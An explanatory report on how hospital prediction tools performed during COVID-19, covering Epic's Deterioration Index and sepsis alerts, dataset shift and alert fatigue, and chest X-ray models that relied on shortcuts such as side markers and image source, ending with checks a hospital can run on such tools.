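Epic's software combines a patient's latest values into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, from admission to discharge. The company built it using data from more than 130,000 hospital stays at three health care organisations between 2012 and 2016.

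Epic's deterioration index uses ordinal logistic regression, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023). The software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. "Ordinal" means that the model ranks outcomes by severity. The less severe outcome is an emergency call or a move to intensive care within 12 hours, and the more severe is death within 38 hours. Epic chose the weights that best fitted its patient data from 2012–2016. It has not published them, so outside researchers cannot recompute the score or adjust it for a new disease.

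The software uses only the latest value of each input, so one odd reading can change the score sharply and the next normal reading can change it back. Singh and colleagues saw large swings between consecutive scores. They recommended judging a patient by whether the score had ever crossed a threshold rather than by its current value.

Hospitals check tools mostly because they are buying them. A hospital that runs Epic's record system has already signed the contract and connected the software to its data, so it can start using the Index without anyone having to ask for evidence. Byrd and colleagues write that their own organisation "silently turned on" the Index in 2020, meaning that it ran a trial without showing staff the scores. The organisation chose to do this, but another hospital could have shown staff the scores from the first day.

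### Choosing patients for a field hospital

In March 2020 Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, forecast that even in the best case it would have three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It prepared a field hospital in an indoor running track for patients who were stable but still needed hospital care. Two weeks before the planned opening, it decided to use the Index to help choose these patients (Reuter, *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*). Karandeep Singh, who chaired the hospital's clinical intelligence committee and led the study of the Index, told MedCity News it was the best option available at the time.

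Choosing patients for a field hospital was a new use for the score. Epic had designed the Index to identify patients likely to deteriorate within hours. A field hospital has less equipment and fewer specialists, so it needs patients who will remain stable for the rest of their illness. A tool that is good at finding the sickest patients may still be poor at identifying which of the others are safe to move.

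Michigan was unusually well placed to check because it had been calculating the Index for every inpatient since late 2018 without showing it to clinicians or using it in any clinical protocol. When COVID-19 arrived, the hospital already had scores for these patients and could compare them with the patients' outcomes. Nobody had acted on the scores, so treatment prompted by a high score could not have distorted the comparison.

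Singh and colleagues analysed 392 admissions for COVID-19 between 9 March and 20 May 2020, leaving out patients who went straight to intensive care. In 103 of them (26%) the patient later needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The AUROC was 0.79. With two intensive care specialists, the team then picked a threshold of 68.8 for patients likely to need intensive care. Of the patients who reached it, 74% deteriorated, but only 39% of the patients who deteriorated ever reached it. Those percentages correspond to the following numbers of admissions:

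| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached 68.8 | 40 | 14 | 54 |
| Score never reached 68.8 | 63 | 275 | 338 |
| Total | 103 | 289 | 392 |

Most flagged patients deteriorated, but so did 63 patients who were never flagged. An unflagged patient still had a 19% chance of deteriorating, not much below the 26% for the whole group. The median warning time was 24 hours, but for a quarter of the patients it was 1.4 hours or less. These results may slightly overstate the score's performance, because the team chose the threshold after seeing how it performed on the same patients.

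The low scores mattered more for the field hospital. The researchers looked at 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not deteriorated. The abstract reports that 14 of them (13%) had never scored above 37.9, and that 90% of this low-risk group stayed well. But 14 is 5% of 286, not 13%. The body of the paper repeats the error but gives enough information to correct it. Of the 286 patients, 55 later deteriorated, and the score had put 91% of those 55, or 50 patients, above the threshold, leaving 5 below it. If those 5 were 10% of the low-risk group, the group had about 50 patients, or 17% of the 286. The printed figure may be left over from an earlier analysis of about 108 patients, of whom 14 would be 13%.

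With the correction, the score looks more useful than the abstract suggests, because it would have freed about 50 beds rather than 14. Moving 50 patients chosen at random to the running track would have included about 10 who later deteriorated, and choosing them with the Index would have cut that to 5. Because the low-risk group was so small, its true rate of deterioration could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The AUROC in these 286 patients was only 0.65.

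"Is that enough to make a decision on? We didn't think so," Singh told Reuter. He said the hospital would have considered using the threshold if patients had far outnumbered its beds. The surge never reached that point.

### Epic's figures and a survey of hospitals

*'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020), a KFF Health News summary of a report by the health news site STAT, described dozens of other hospitals using the Index in April 2020 while many were still struggling to validate it on COVID-19 patients. Hospitals also used it in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds, as Singh and colleagues point out, so a score that led one hospital to call the intensive care team could lead to no action in another.

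In a May announcement, Epic (2020) describes the 16,000 COVID-19 patients in its validation claim only as patients for whom 21 organisations were using the Index. Epic attributes the evidence of accuracy to a study at six health systems but gives no AUROC, sensitivity or threshold for that study.

It does give two results from one user, Parkview Health. Of the hospitalised patients who scored in the "middle zone", 75% eventually went to intensive care. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients there were and where the zone began, but if three-quarters of patients with a middling score needed intensive care, Parkview's staff would have been badly wrong to treat them as a medium risk. Of the patients who needed a ventilator, the Index had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in "more than 40%" of cases. More than half may therefore have had no such warning,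 which is roughly in line with the 39% sensitivity at Michigan.

To find out how common such tools were, Reuter of MedCity News contacted 80 hospitals between January and April 2021 about the decision-support systems they had introduced in the pandemic. Of the 26 that replied, 12 (46%) had used machine learning or an automated decision system. Because 54 hospitals didn't answer, the share for all 80 could be anywhere from 15% to 83%. None of the models the hospitals had built themselves had FDA clearance, and most of the tools they had brought in from outside had gone through no regulatory review, in part because US law exempts some decision software. Some hospitals had evaluated their models only on past records. Most of the hospitals surveyed did not tell patients when a model was used in their care.

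A year into the pandemic, more than 100 hospitals were using the Index, but Michigan's was still the only published study of it.

### Later tests of the Index

Byrd and colleagues tested the Index on 13,737 patients at eight Midwestern hospitals, two academic and six community, from January to May 2021. They found an AUROC of 0.759 when they took every 15-minute score separately and checked whether the patient deteriorated within the next 12 hours. The AUROC was 0.685, which they judged poor, when they took only the highest score from each hospital stay and checked whether the patient deteriorated at any later time.

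Epic's own figures also changed with the method. It first reported an average AUROC of 0.801, calculated per stay. In late 2022 it began counting every score, saying this better matched what clinicians experience, and its figure fell to 0.710.

Whether a study counts individual scores or whole stays affects the positive predictive value even more. At Michigan, 74% of patients whose score reached 68.8 deteriorated. In the Midwestern hospitals, at an almost identical threshold of 68.3, only 10% of scores were followed by a deterioration within 12 hours. Part of the gap arises because 26% of the Michigan admissions ended badly, compared with 10% of the Midwestern ones. Much of the rest comes from counting individual scores over 12 hours instead of whole stays. Both figures are correct, but a ward manager estimating how many calls the tool will generate has to ask which one the vendor is quoting.

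Catching half of the deteriorations within 12 hours required a threshold of 37.4, at which staff would have had to look at 48 high scores for each one that came before a deterioration. Sensitivity for people under 60 was just over half that for older people, perhaps because age is one of the inputs and a younger patient needs worse vital signs to reach the same score. Sensitivity was also about a third lower for American Indian and Alaska Native patients than for white patients, but that estimate is uncertain because only 33 of the former deteriorated.

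The researchers also read the records of a sample of patients who had deteriorated. They reported preventability for 43 events, judging 23 clearly not preventable and 16 unlikely to have been preventable. If that is typical, even a perfect warning would have helped with only about one event in ten.

A simpler score may do as well or better. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores, including Epic's, on 362,926 patient encounters in Yale's health system. A machine-learning model called eCART ranked first, with an AUROC of 0.895. The National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI, ranked second, at 0.831. The Royal College of Physicians in London published it as a free table of points for vital signs, which a nurse can add up on paper. The researchers' listed affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells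 eCART, which is a reason for some caution about eCART's first place but doesn't explain why the National Early Warning Score outperformed Epic's Index.

Whether a score helps patients also depends on what staff do when it rises. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital built a response around the Index before using it for alerts. The hospital first validated the score on 6,232 of its own patients and chose a threshold of 65. At that level, about one alert in five was correct, and the alerts caught about one emergency in five. From January 2021, in four medical units, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who met to go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps.

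Gallo and colleagues evaluated Stanford's alerts without a randomised trial, by comparing patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with those whose highest score fell just above it. Patients who peak at 64 and 66 are about equally ill, but staff get an alert only for the second, so a sudden difference in outcomes at 65 is probably due to the alert and the meeting. Among 963 patients within seven points of the threshold, those just above it were an estimated 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team (staff who rush to a deteriorating patient), move to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1 points). The researchers found no such drop in records from before the alerts began.

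This is the best evidence that the Index can do some good, but it is fragile. The result lost statistical significance when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, and they found no clear difference in deaths. The study also counted a call to the rapid response team as a bad outcome, and if the meeting had already brought the doctor to the bedside, that call could become unnecessary without any improvement in the patient's health. Most of the estimated reduction was in transfers to intensive care, which makes that explanation less likely, although the reduction in transfers was not significant on its own. The study tested the score, the alert and the meeting together, so a hospital that only switches on the score has no reason to expect the same result.

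### The sepsis alert

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. Like the Index, it produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score is supposed to be the percentage chance of the patient developing sepsis in the next six hours, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Michigan's wards received an alert whenever the score reached 6, and many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6.

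In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the hospital stopped the alerts because nurses were reporting levels that Singh later called "untenable". In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the rise was real and whether it was confined to Michigan. They counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day at a threshold of 6, and aligned the hospitals' data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

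| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many relatively healthy patients, but that can explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing by the third week would have triggered an alert, the remaining 6,634 would have produced the same 953 alerts a day as before, or 14% of patients. The actual number was 1,363. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual, from COVID-19 patients whose symptoms the model mistook for a different illness, or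 from both.

The sepsis model had performed poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. It reached the alert threshold in 6,971 stays, of which about seven in eight were false alarms and 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. In only 183 stays, or one for every 38 flagged, the model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics.

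Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Singh explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis clinicians had already recognised. Some of its predictions looked correct in testing because it was scoring patients whose doctors were already treating them. The Michigan team discarded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, and used a definition of sepsis closer to the one US health agencies use. Singh thought Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, but did not think it had made a mistake in its analysis.

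### How a new disease breaks a score

In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give Michigan's sepsis alert as an extreme example of dataset shift. They write that COVID-19 "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis".

For example, suppose that before the pandemic, 30 of every 100 patients with a fever and fast breathing had bacterial sepsis. A model trained on their records gives patients with these signs a 30% risk. During the pandemic, for every 100 such patients, another 150 arrive with the same signs caused by COVID-19, and 6 of them also have bacterial sepsis. Now 36 of the 250 patients have it, or 14%, but the model still gives each patient a 30% risk because its weights have not changed. This error occurs even when nurses record every temperature correctly and the software runs as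 designed, because the old records contained no disease that caused these signs so often without bacterial sepsis.

The alert then adds work on the ward, because it is meant to prompt a response such as an examination, blood cultures and antibiotics. When each nurse gets more alerts, they pay less attention to each alert and are more likely to overlook a patient who does have bacterial sepsis.

In a second kind of shift, the signs mean the same thing, but the number of patients who have them changes. If COVID-19 patients with failing organs really were at high risk of sepsis, the extra alerts would have been accurate but too numerous for staff to answer. Counting alerts cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy during the pandemic. Finlayson and colleagues, who included Singh, described Michigan's extra alerts as spurious but published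 no count of false alarms. Their judgement is plausible, and they knew the ward. However, even accurate alerts might have led to the wrong care, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis response around bacteria.

Epic's Deterioration Index ranked COVID-19 patients by risk at least as well as it ranked other patients. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, compared it at Michigan with their own model, PICTURE. Epic's score had an AUROC of 0.763 in ward patients from 2019 and 0.803 in COVID-19 patients in 2020. PICTURE did better in both groups, at 0.819 and 0.849. The inputs that mattered most to PICTURE in COVID-19 patients were fast breathing, oxygen support, low oxygen saturation and impaired consciousness, which are warning signs in almost any serious illness. A score that predicts deterioration from any cause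 is probably more likely to stay accurate in a new disease than one that has to identify the cause.

The share of the Index's alerts that were false alarms still depended on how common emergencies were. In the same study, 4.0% of stays among the 2019 patients involved an emergency, compared with 24.3% among those with COVID-19, so the same threshold could have a very different positive predictive value in the two groups.

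### Noticing the failure and switching off the alert

Nurses noticed the problem at Michigan because false alarms interrupt the people who receive them. Missed cases are harder to notice, as at Bolton, and finding them takes someone who can match scores with later diagnoses, transfers and deaths.

Finlayson and colleagues divide the work between clinicians and a governance committee. Clinicians should report when a tool's predictions start to differ from their judgement, or when their patients or practices have changed. The committee should monitor the tool's accuracy and calibration, along with the mix of diagnoses. It should also make reporting easy and tell staff what happened after they raised a concern, since busy staff are unlikely to keep reporting if nothing seems to happen.

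The counts from the 24 hospitals suggest that the share of patients with an alert is an earlier warning sign than the total number of alerts. The total was slightly below its previous level one week after the first case and only 13% above it after two weeks, but the share had already risen from 9% to 15%. A hospital that tracked this share weekly could have started asking questions a week or more before Michigan's nurses got the alerts stopped. The calculation needs only the number of alerts and the number of patients, not outcome data. A clinician can then review a sample of the flagged patients' records to check whether the extra alerts are false.

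Some shifts come from changes in the hospital's own routine. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more useful to a prediction model than the result. A doctor who orders a test at three in the morning is usually worried about the patient, so the timing helps the model predict what will happen. If a hospital starts ordering the same set of tests for every COVID-19 patient on arrival, the order no longer carries that information. Another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care, suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital changed its data software, because the new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Nurses and doctors would have had little chance of spotting either cause. The IT staff who make such changes need to know which models depend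 on the data.

At Michigan, the hospital's clinical AI committee, which Singh chaired, had the authority to switch off the sepsis alert. The nurses' complaints therefore reached people who had the technical knowledge to judge them and the power to act. Even so, the alert stayed on for more than three weeks after the first COVID-19 admission. In a hospital without such a committee, ward staff may not know who can turn off an alert that came with the record system.

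Switching off the model could also harm patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. In the hospital's 2018–2019 data, the model flagged 38 patients for each one whose sepsis had not been treated promptly, so the nurses probably lost little when it was switched off. Without such local data, a committee has to choose between overloading nurses and missing an unknown number of patients.

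### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of the sepsis model in 2022. It no longer relies on billing codes to define sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan, between 2023 and 2025. The new version's AUROCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original in the same hospitals. All four systems used the original for live alerts until the new version replaced it, so Michigan had turned it back on at some point.

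The new version is clearly better, but its scores are not comparable between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught far fewer cases. Even with each site's own threshold, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

The 60% figure also excludes some of the patients who were sickest on arrival. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded anyone who already met the definition of sepsis by then. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those patients are counted as missed, the model gave advance warning of about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

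Local tuning fits the model to patients the hospital has already treated. In a new epidemic, the tuned model would start with the same disadvantage as the old version, and the hospital would need enough new cases to retrain it. As of August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

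## COVID-19 image models that relied on irrelevant features

Epic's scores at least used measurements a doctor would recognise, such as pulse and breathing rate. An image model gets only pixels, and nobody chooses which ones it uses. Training adjusts the model until its answers match the labels on the training images, and it can use any visible difference between positive and negative images to match them. That difference might be a cloudy patch in the lung, but it might also be the lettering in a corner of the X-ray or the height of the patient's shoulders. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on irrelevant features, as the hip-fracture model did. Much of the early work on COVID-19 chest X-rays was prone to it, including models with near-perfect scores.

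### How the source of an image predicts its label

In early 2020 few hospitals had enough COVID-19 X-rays to train a model, so many developers took positive images from new public collections and negative images from archives that other hospitals had released before the pandemic. The two sets also differed in scanners, image processing, lettering and the way patients stood. A model could therefore label every image correctly by recognising its source, without using the lungs.

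Suppose a model can detect only which of two hospitals an image came from, and scores every image from hospital A above every image from hospital B. If p is the share of positive images that come from A, and q is the share of negative images that do, then

AUROC = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

The model ranks a positive and a negative image from different hospitals by hospital alone, and it ranks a pair from the same hospital at random. If hospital A supplied 80% of the positives and 30% of the negatives, the model would score 0.75. It would score a perfect 1 if hospital A supplied all the positives and none of the negatives.

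Researchers had measured this effect before the pandemic. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), a pneumonia model trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same systems, but 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking the patients in the first test only by their hospital system's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861.

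Developers normally set some images aside for testing. That doesn't expose the problem if the test images come from the same collection, because they contain the same clue.

### Rebuilding and testing typical models

At the University of Washington, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that other groups were publishing. Those groups had mostly released instructions instead of finished models, so the team made and tested hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They trained the models on one of two datasets:

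| | Negative X-rays | Positive X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 112,120 from one US hospital | 408 from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and images from websites |
| Dataset II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

Dataset I followed the usual approach. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, since its images came from one region and one research group had published them.

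DeGrave and colleagues' models each reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the dataset they were trained on. When the team tested each model on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.76 for one and 0.70 for the other, a loss of roughly half their advantage over guessing.

The researchers had expected Dataset II to produce a sounder model, but it didn't. Their description of the images suggests one reason. About 58% of the positive X-rays in Dataset II, but only 5% of the negative ones, were front-to-back views, which radiographers use for patients too sick to move easily. By the formula above, sorting the images by view alone would give an AUROC of 0.77.

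The team also looked for other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also persisted when the team counted an outside X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so infected patients with clear lungs could not be the cause.

To see what the models were using, the team first made saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows added to published figures, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained another kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives and vice versa. This network added or removed cloudiness in the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also altered the side markers and the borders. The original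 models usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

Finally, the researchers edited images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers and left the lungs alone. The model's estimate that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Almost none of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The infected patient's estimate stayed at about 99%, so the model was also using other features. Editing an image gives more convincing evidence than a saliency map because it changes one thing and measures the result, but these figures come from a single pair of images.

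Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could identify a patient's sex and the X-ray view in both datasets. If more men than women are infected at both hospitals, a model can improve its accuracy at both by detecting sex. The team concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that image models can also infer a patient's recorded race from X-rays. No approval test had checked for this emergent ability. It matters for triage because infection rates and access to testing can differ between racial groups. A model trained on data that reflect these differences could score patients partly by race, and its overall accuracy would not reveal this.

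It is unclear how many models with these faults were used on patients. DeGrave told the university's Allen School (2021) that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because most hospitals diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. There was evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was not known whether they used it for care or only for research. But MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* reports that Laure Wynants, an epidemiologist at Maastricht University, said hospitals had used a few of the tools she had reviewed. Some doctors told her they weren't allowed to name their software. Some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with suppliers, which would make it harder for them to warn each other about a fault.

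### What the reviews counted

Two large reviews examined the published models. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched papers released between January and early October 2020 and found 415 relevant ones on chest X-rays and CT scans. They reviewed in detail the 61 that passed their documentation checks, and none described a model fit for clinical use.

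The reviewers rated 54 of the 61 papers at high risk of bias in at least one respect, so the reported accuracy could easily be wrong. In 47 papers, the developers had tested the model only on images from the same source as the training data. Another 13 reported a test on outside images, but in one of these the developers had not realised that the outside collection contained two of the collections they had trained on. Roberts and colleagues call such repackaged collections "Frankenstein datasets".

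In 16 papers, the comparison group came from a well-known set of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could do well by telling adults from small children. The review also cites an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, and could "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUROC of 0.68.

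The reviewers excluded most of the 415 papers before the detailed review, many for poor documentation, and they stress that excluding a paper was not a judgment on its model. MIT Technology Review therefore overstated the result when it reported that the team had looked at 415 tools and found none fit for use. Still, a hospital could not have safely bought software based on a poorly documented paper, because it could not tell how the developers had built the software.

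The other review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), included models based on symptoms and blood tests as well as images, and its team updated it as new work appeared. The first update, with papers up to 7 April 2020, covered 66 models, of which 34 used images for diagnosis. All 66 were at high or unclear risk of bias. The main reasons were unrepresentative comparison patients, the exclusion of patients whose outcome was not yet known, vague reporting, and overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of a small training set. By mid-2021 the review covered 232 models. According to MIT Technology Review, none was fit for clinical use, but two were promising enough for further testing.

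Derek Driggs, a Cambridge machine-learning researcher who worked on the Roberts review, told the magazine that his own group had also built a model that relied on an irrelevant feature. The group had trained it on images of patients lying down and standing up. Because the patients lying down were more likely to be seriously ill, the model learned to predict severe COVID-19 from a person's position.

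### COVID-Net in Leeds, Lima and Glasgow

Both reviews assessed papers without running the models on new patients. Other researchers did run models on new patients, and they often tested COVID-Net, one of the first open-source models for COVID-19. Its developers had reported 94.3% accuracy and 95% sensitivity.

*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) covers COVID-Net and two other published models, all of which had AUROCs above 0.93 on COVIDx, the public collection used to train COVID-Net. But on X-rays from Leeds Teaching Hospitals, they could not separate the groups of patients a hospital would need to tell apart. A clinical review of 500 saliency maps from the COVIDx test showed that the models often responded to bones and soft tissue instead of the cloudy lungs typical of COVID-19.

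A hospital can learn a lot from testing models on its own images, but the results of a small test are easy to overinterpret. *Evaluation of multiple open-source deep learning models for detecting and grading COVID-19* (Risman, Trelles and Denning, 2021) tested three models on 129 X-rays from a hospital in Lima, Peru, 22 of them from patients with a positive swab test. COVID-Net had an AUROC of 0.67 and a sensitivity of 59%. CheXNet, a general chest X-ray model from 2018 that had never been trained on COVID-19, had an AUROC of 0.78, but the difference could have been due to chance.

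The hospital had X-ray machines from two manufacturers, Philips and Agfa, and COVID-Net's AUROC was 0.735 on one maker's images and 0.598 on the other's. The abstract gives the higher figure for Philips, but the results table, text and discussion all give it for Agfa, so the abstract is probably wrong. If so, a hospital with Philips machines that read only the abstract would have wrongly expected COVID-Net to do better on its images than on Agfa images.

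Risman and colleagues suggest that COVID-Net may have learned to associate one type of machine, or its settings, with COVID-19. They also noticed that radiographers had used a contrast-enhancing grid for most of the Agfa images but few of the Philips ones. Either could explain the gap between the two machines' results, but a gap of this size could also easily arise by chance, since the 95% confidence intervals were 0.54 to 0.90 for Agfa and 0.40 to 0.79 for Philips. The result is a good reason to collect more images from each machine before blaming either one.

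In Glasgow, COVID-Net labelled 98% of emergency patients' X-rays as COVID-19. Its sensitivity was therefore 99%, but its AUROC was 0.54 and only 7% of the patients it flagged were infected. A nurse or doctor would have noticed this failure within a shift. The accuracy in Lima would have been much harder to judge at the bedside, because a model that is right about two-thirds of the time gives a believable mix of results.

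### CovIx in Glasgow

The researchers who ran that test had built their own model, CovIx. *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* (Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues, 2021) describes how they avoided the most obvious shortcut. They developed CovIx on 293,143 X-rays from 14 hospital sites in NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde. They used the 284,904 taken before the pandemic only to teach the network general chest findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart. For the COVID-19 labels, they used 8,239 X-rays from March to May 2020, of which 1,650 were positive. The positive and negative patients had come through the same hospitals in the same months with suspected COVID-19, so the source of an image no longer indicated its label. One of CovIx's three networks also worked only on patches centred on the lungs.

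The team then tested CovIx on 3,289 X-rays from patients who came to four emergency departments with symptoms between June and September 2020. Its AUROC was 0.86, much better than COVID-Net's on the same images, though two of the researchers worked for Bering Limited, which helped develop CovIx.

The CovIx paper's abstract reports a sensitivity of "up to 0.83", but that applies only to patients aged roughly 49 to 60. Across all ages, CovIx found 55% of infected patients, and 40% of the patients it flagged were infected. It did better than four radiologists on a sample of 100 X-rays, finding 82% of the infected patients. But that sample included only 17 infected patients, and CovIx's much lower sensitivity in the full test suggests that the sample result overstates its performance.

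Testing on later patients, as in Glasgow, rules out several of the faults the reviews found. The test images cannot have been used in training. If the developers include everyone who arrives, they cannot have picked clear-cut cases, and the disease is as common in the test as on the ward. In Glasgow, the disease accounted for 20% of the training images but 8% of the test images. This kind of change made Epic's alerts hard to interpret.

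CovIx could still have relied on shortcuts that persist within the same hospitals. It had higher sensitivity on front-to-back X-rays and in men. Both groups may have had more severe disease, as the researchers argue, but the model could also have been using the view or the patient's sex directly. The team also ran CovIx on 5,000 emergency X-rays taken before COVID-19 existed. It flagged only 156 (3%), which is reassuring, but radiologists had reported 80 of those as normal, so it is unclear what CovIx had detected in them.

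The test also could not show how CovIx would perform in another health system, because all the test sites belonged to the organisation that supplied the training images. It also did not measure whether the results would have changed anyone's care.

A model's accuracy can stay similar across hospitals when developers collect the data carefully. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on four datasets from different places. With the same threshold for all four, sensitivity ranged only from 45% to 52%. The AUROCs are close to CovIx's and to the 0.81 that CAD4COVID-XRay achieved in its Dutch test, and far below the 0.99 that shortcuts can produce.

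Some infected patients have normal chest X-rays, which limits how well any reader can detect infection from the images. If a share m of infected patients have X-rays that look exactly like those of uninfected patients, a reader who judges the remaining X-rays perfectly would reach an AUROC of 1 − m/2. Murphy and colleagues cited a study in which 31% of hospital patients had normal X-rays on admission, which gives a limit of about 0.85. The limit is somewhat higher if many uninfected patients have other visible diseases, because the reader can rule those patients out. A supplier that claims 0.99 for detecting infection in an ordinary mix of emergency patients should therefore have to explain which signs its software uses.

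### Newer models and better datasets

Changing the type of network has not solved the problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares several designs, including some newer than those of 2020, on four large public collections. Every design did well on new images from its own collection and significantly worse on the others. Measures that depend on how often a flag is right dropped more, and more often, than the AUROC, so a buyer who sees only AUROCs would underestimate the problem. The drop doesn't prove that a model used shortcuts, because the collections also differ in their patients and labelling methods.

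Reliance on irrelevant features seems to depend more on the data than on the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models, called detectives, that each detect one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive X-rays from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same property. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, but none in three collections compiled by medical professionals. A dataset that passes this test could still contain shortcuts that the detectives cannot detect.

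Developers can also check their images automatically with the free software presented in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which picks out images for a person to review. According to the paper's introduction, shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and adding more data does not necessarily help. A hospital buying a finished product usually cannot inspect the training images, so it has to look for shortcuts in the product's results.

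### Checks a hospital can run in a day

Joseph Janizek, who worked with DeGrave, warned that an AI system might appear to work well on a handful of X-rays and that problems only become clear across many images. A hospital physicist or data scientist can check a tool for reliance on irrelevant features in about a day, using a few hundred recent X-rays, the tool's scores and the patients' laboratory results.

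1. **Try to predict infection without the images.** Rank the patients by the infection rate for their scanner, ward or X-ray view, and calculate the AUROC. If this simple ranking does nearly as well as the tool, the tool may be detecting little else.
2. **Split the tool's results by scanner, ward and X-ray view, and by age, sex and recorded ethnicity.** Compare both the AUROC and the sensitivity at the threshold the hospital plans to use. If the tool ranks patients well overall but poorly within each ward, its scores may mostly reflect which ward they are on. Small groups need care. With 25 infected patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way, and with 100 it is uncertain by about 8. Image files may also lack the necessary details: in Glasgow, 80% did not record the view.
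3. **Run the tool on X-rays from before the disease existed.** Every flag for the new disease is then a false alarm. If most of them come from one machine or one type of patient, that is a strong clue.
4. **Cover the side markers and crop the edges on about 50 images.** The scores should hardly change.
5. **Black out the lungs and run the tool again.** Its AUROC should fall most of the way to 0.5. If it stays well above that, the tool is getting information from somewhere else in the image.

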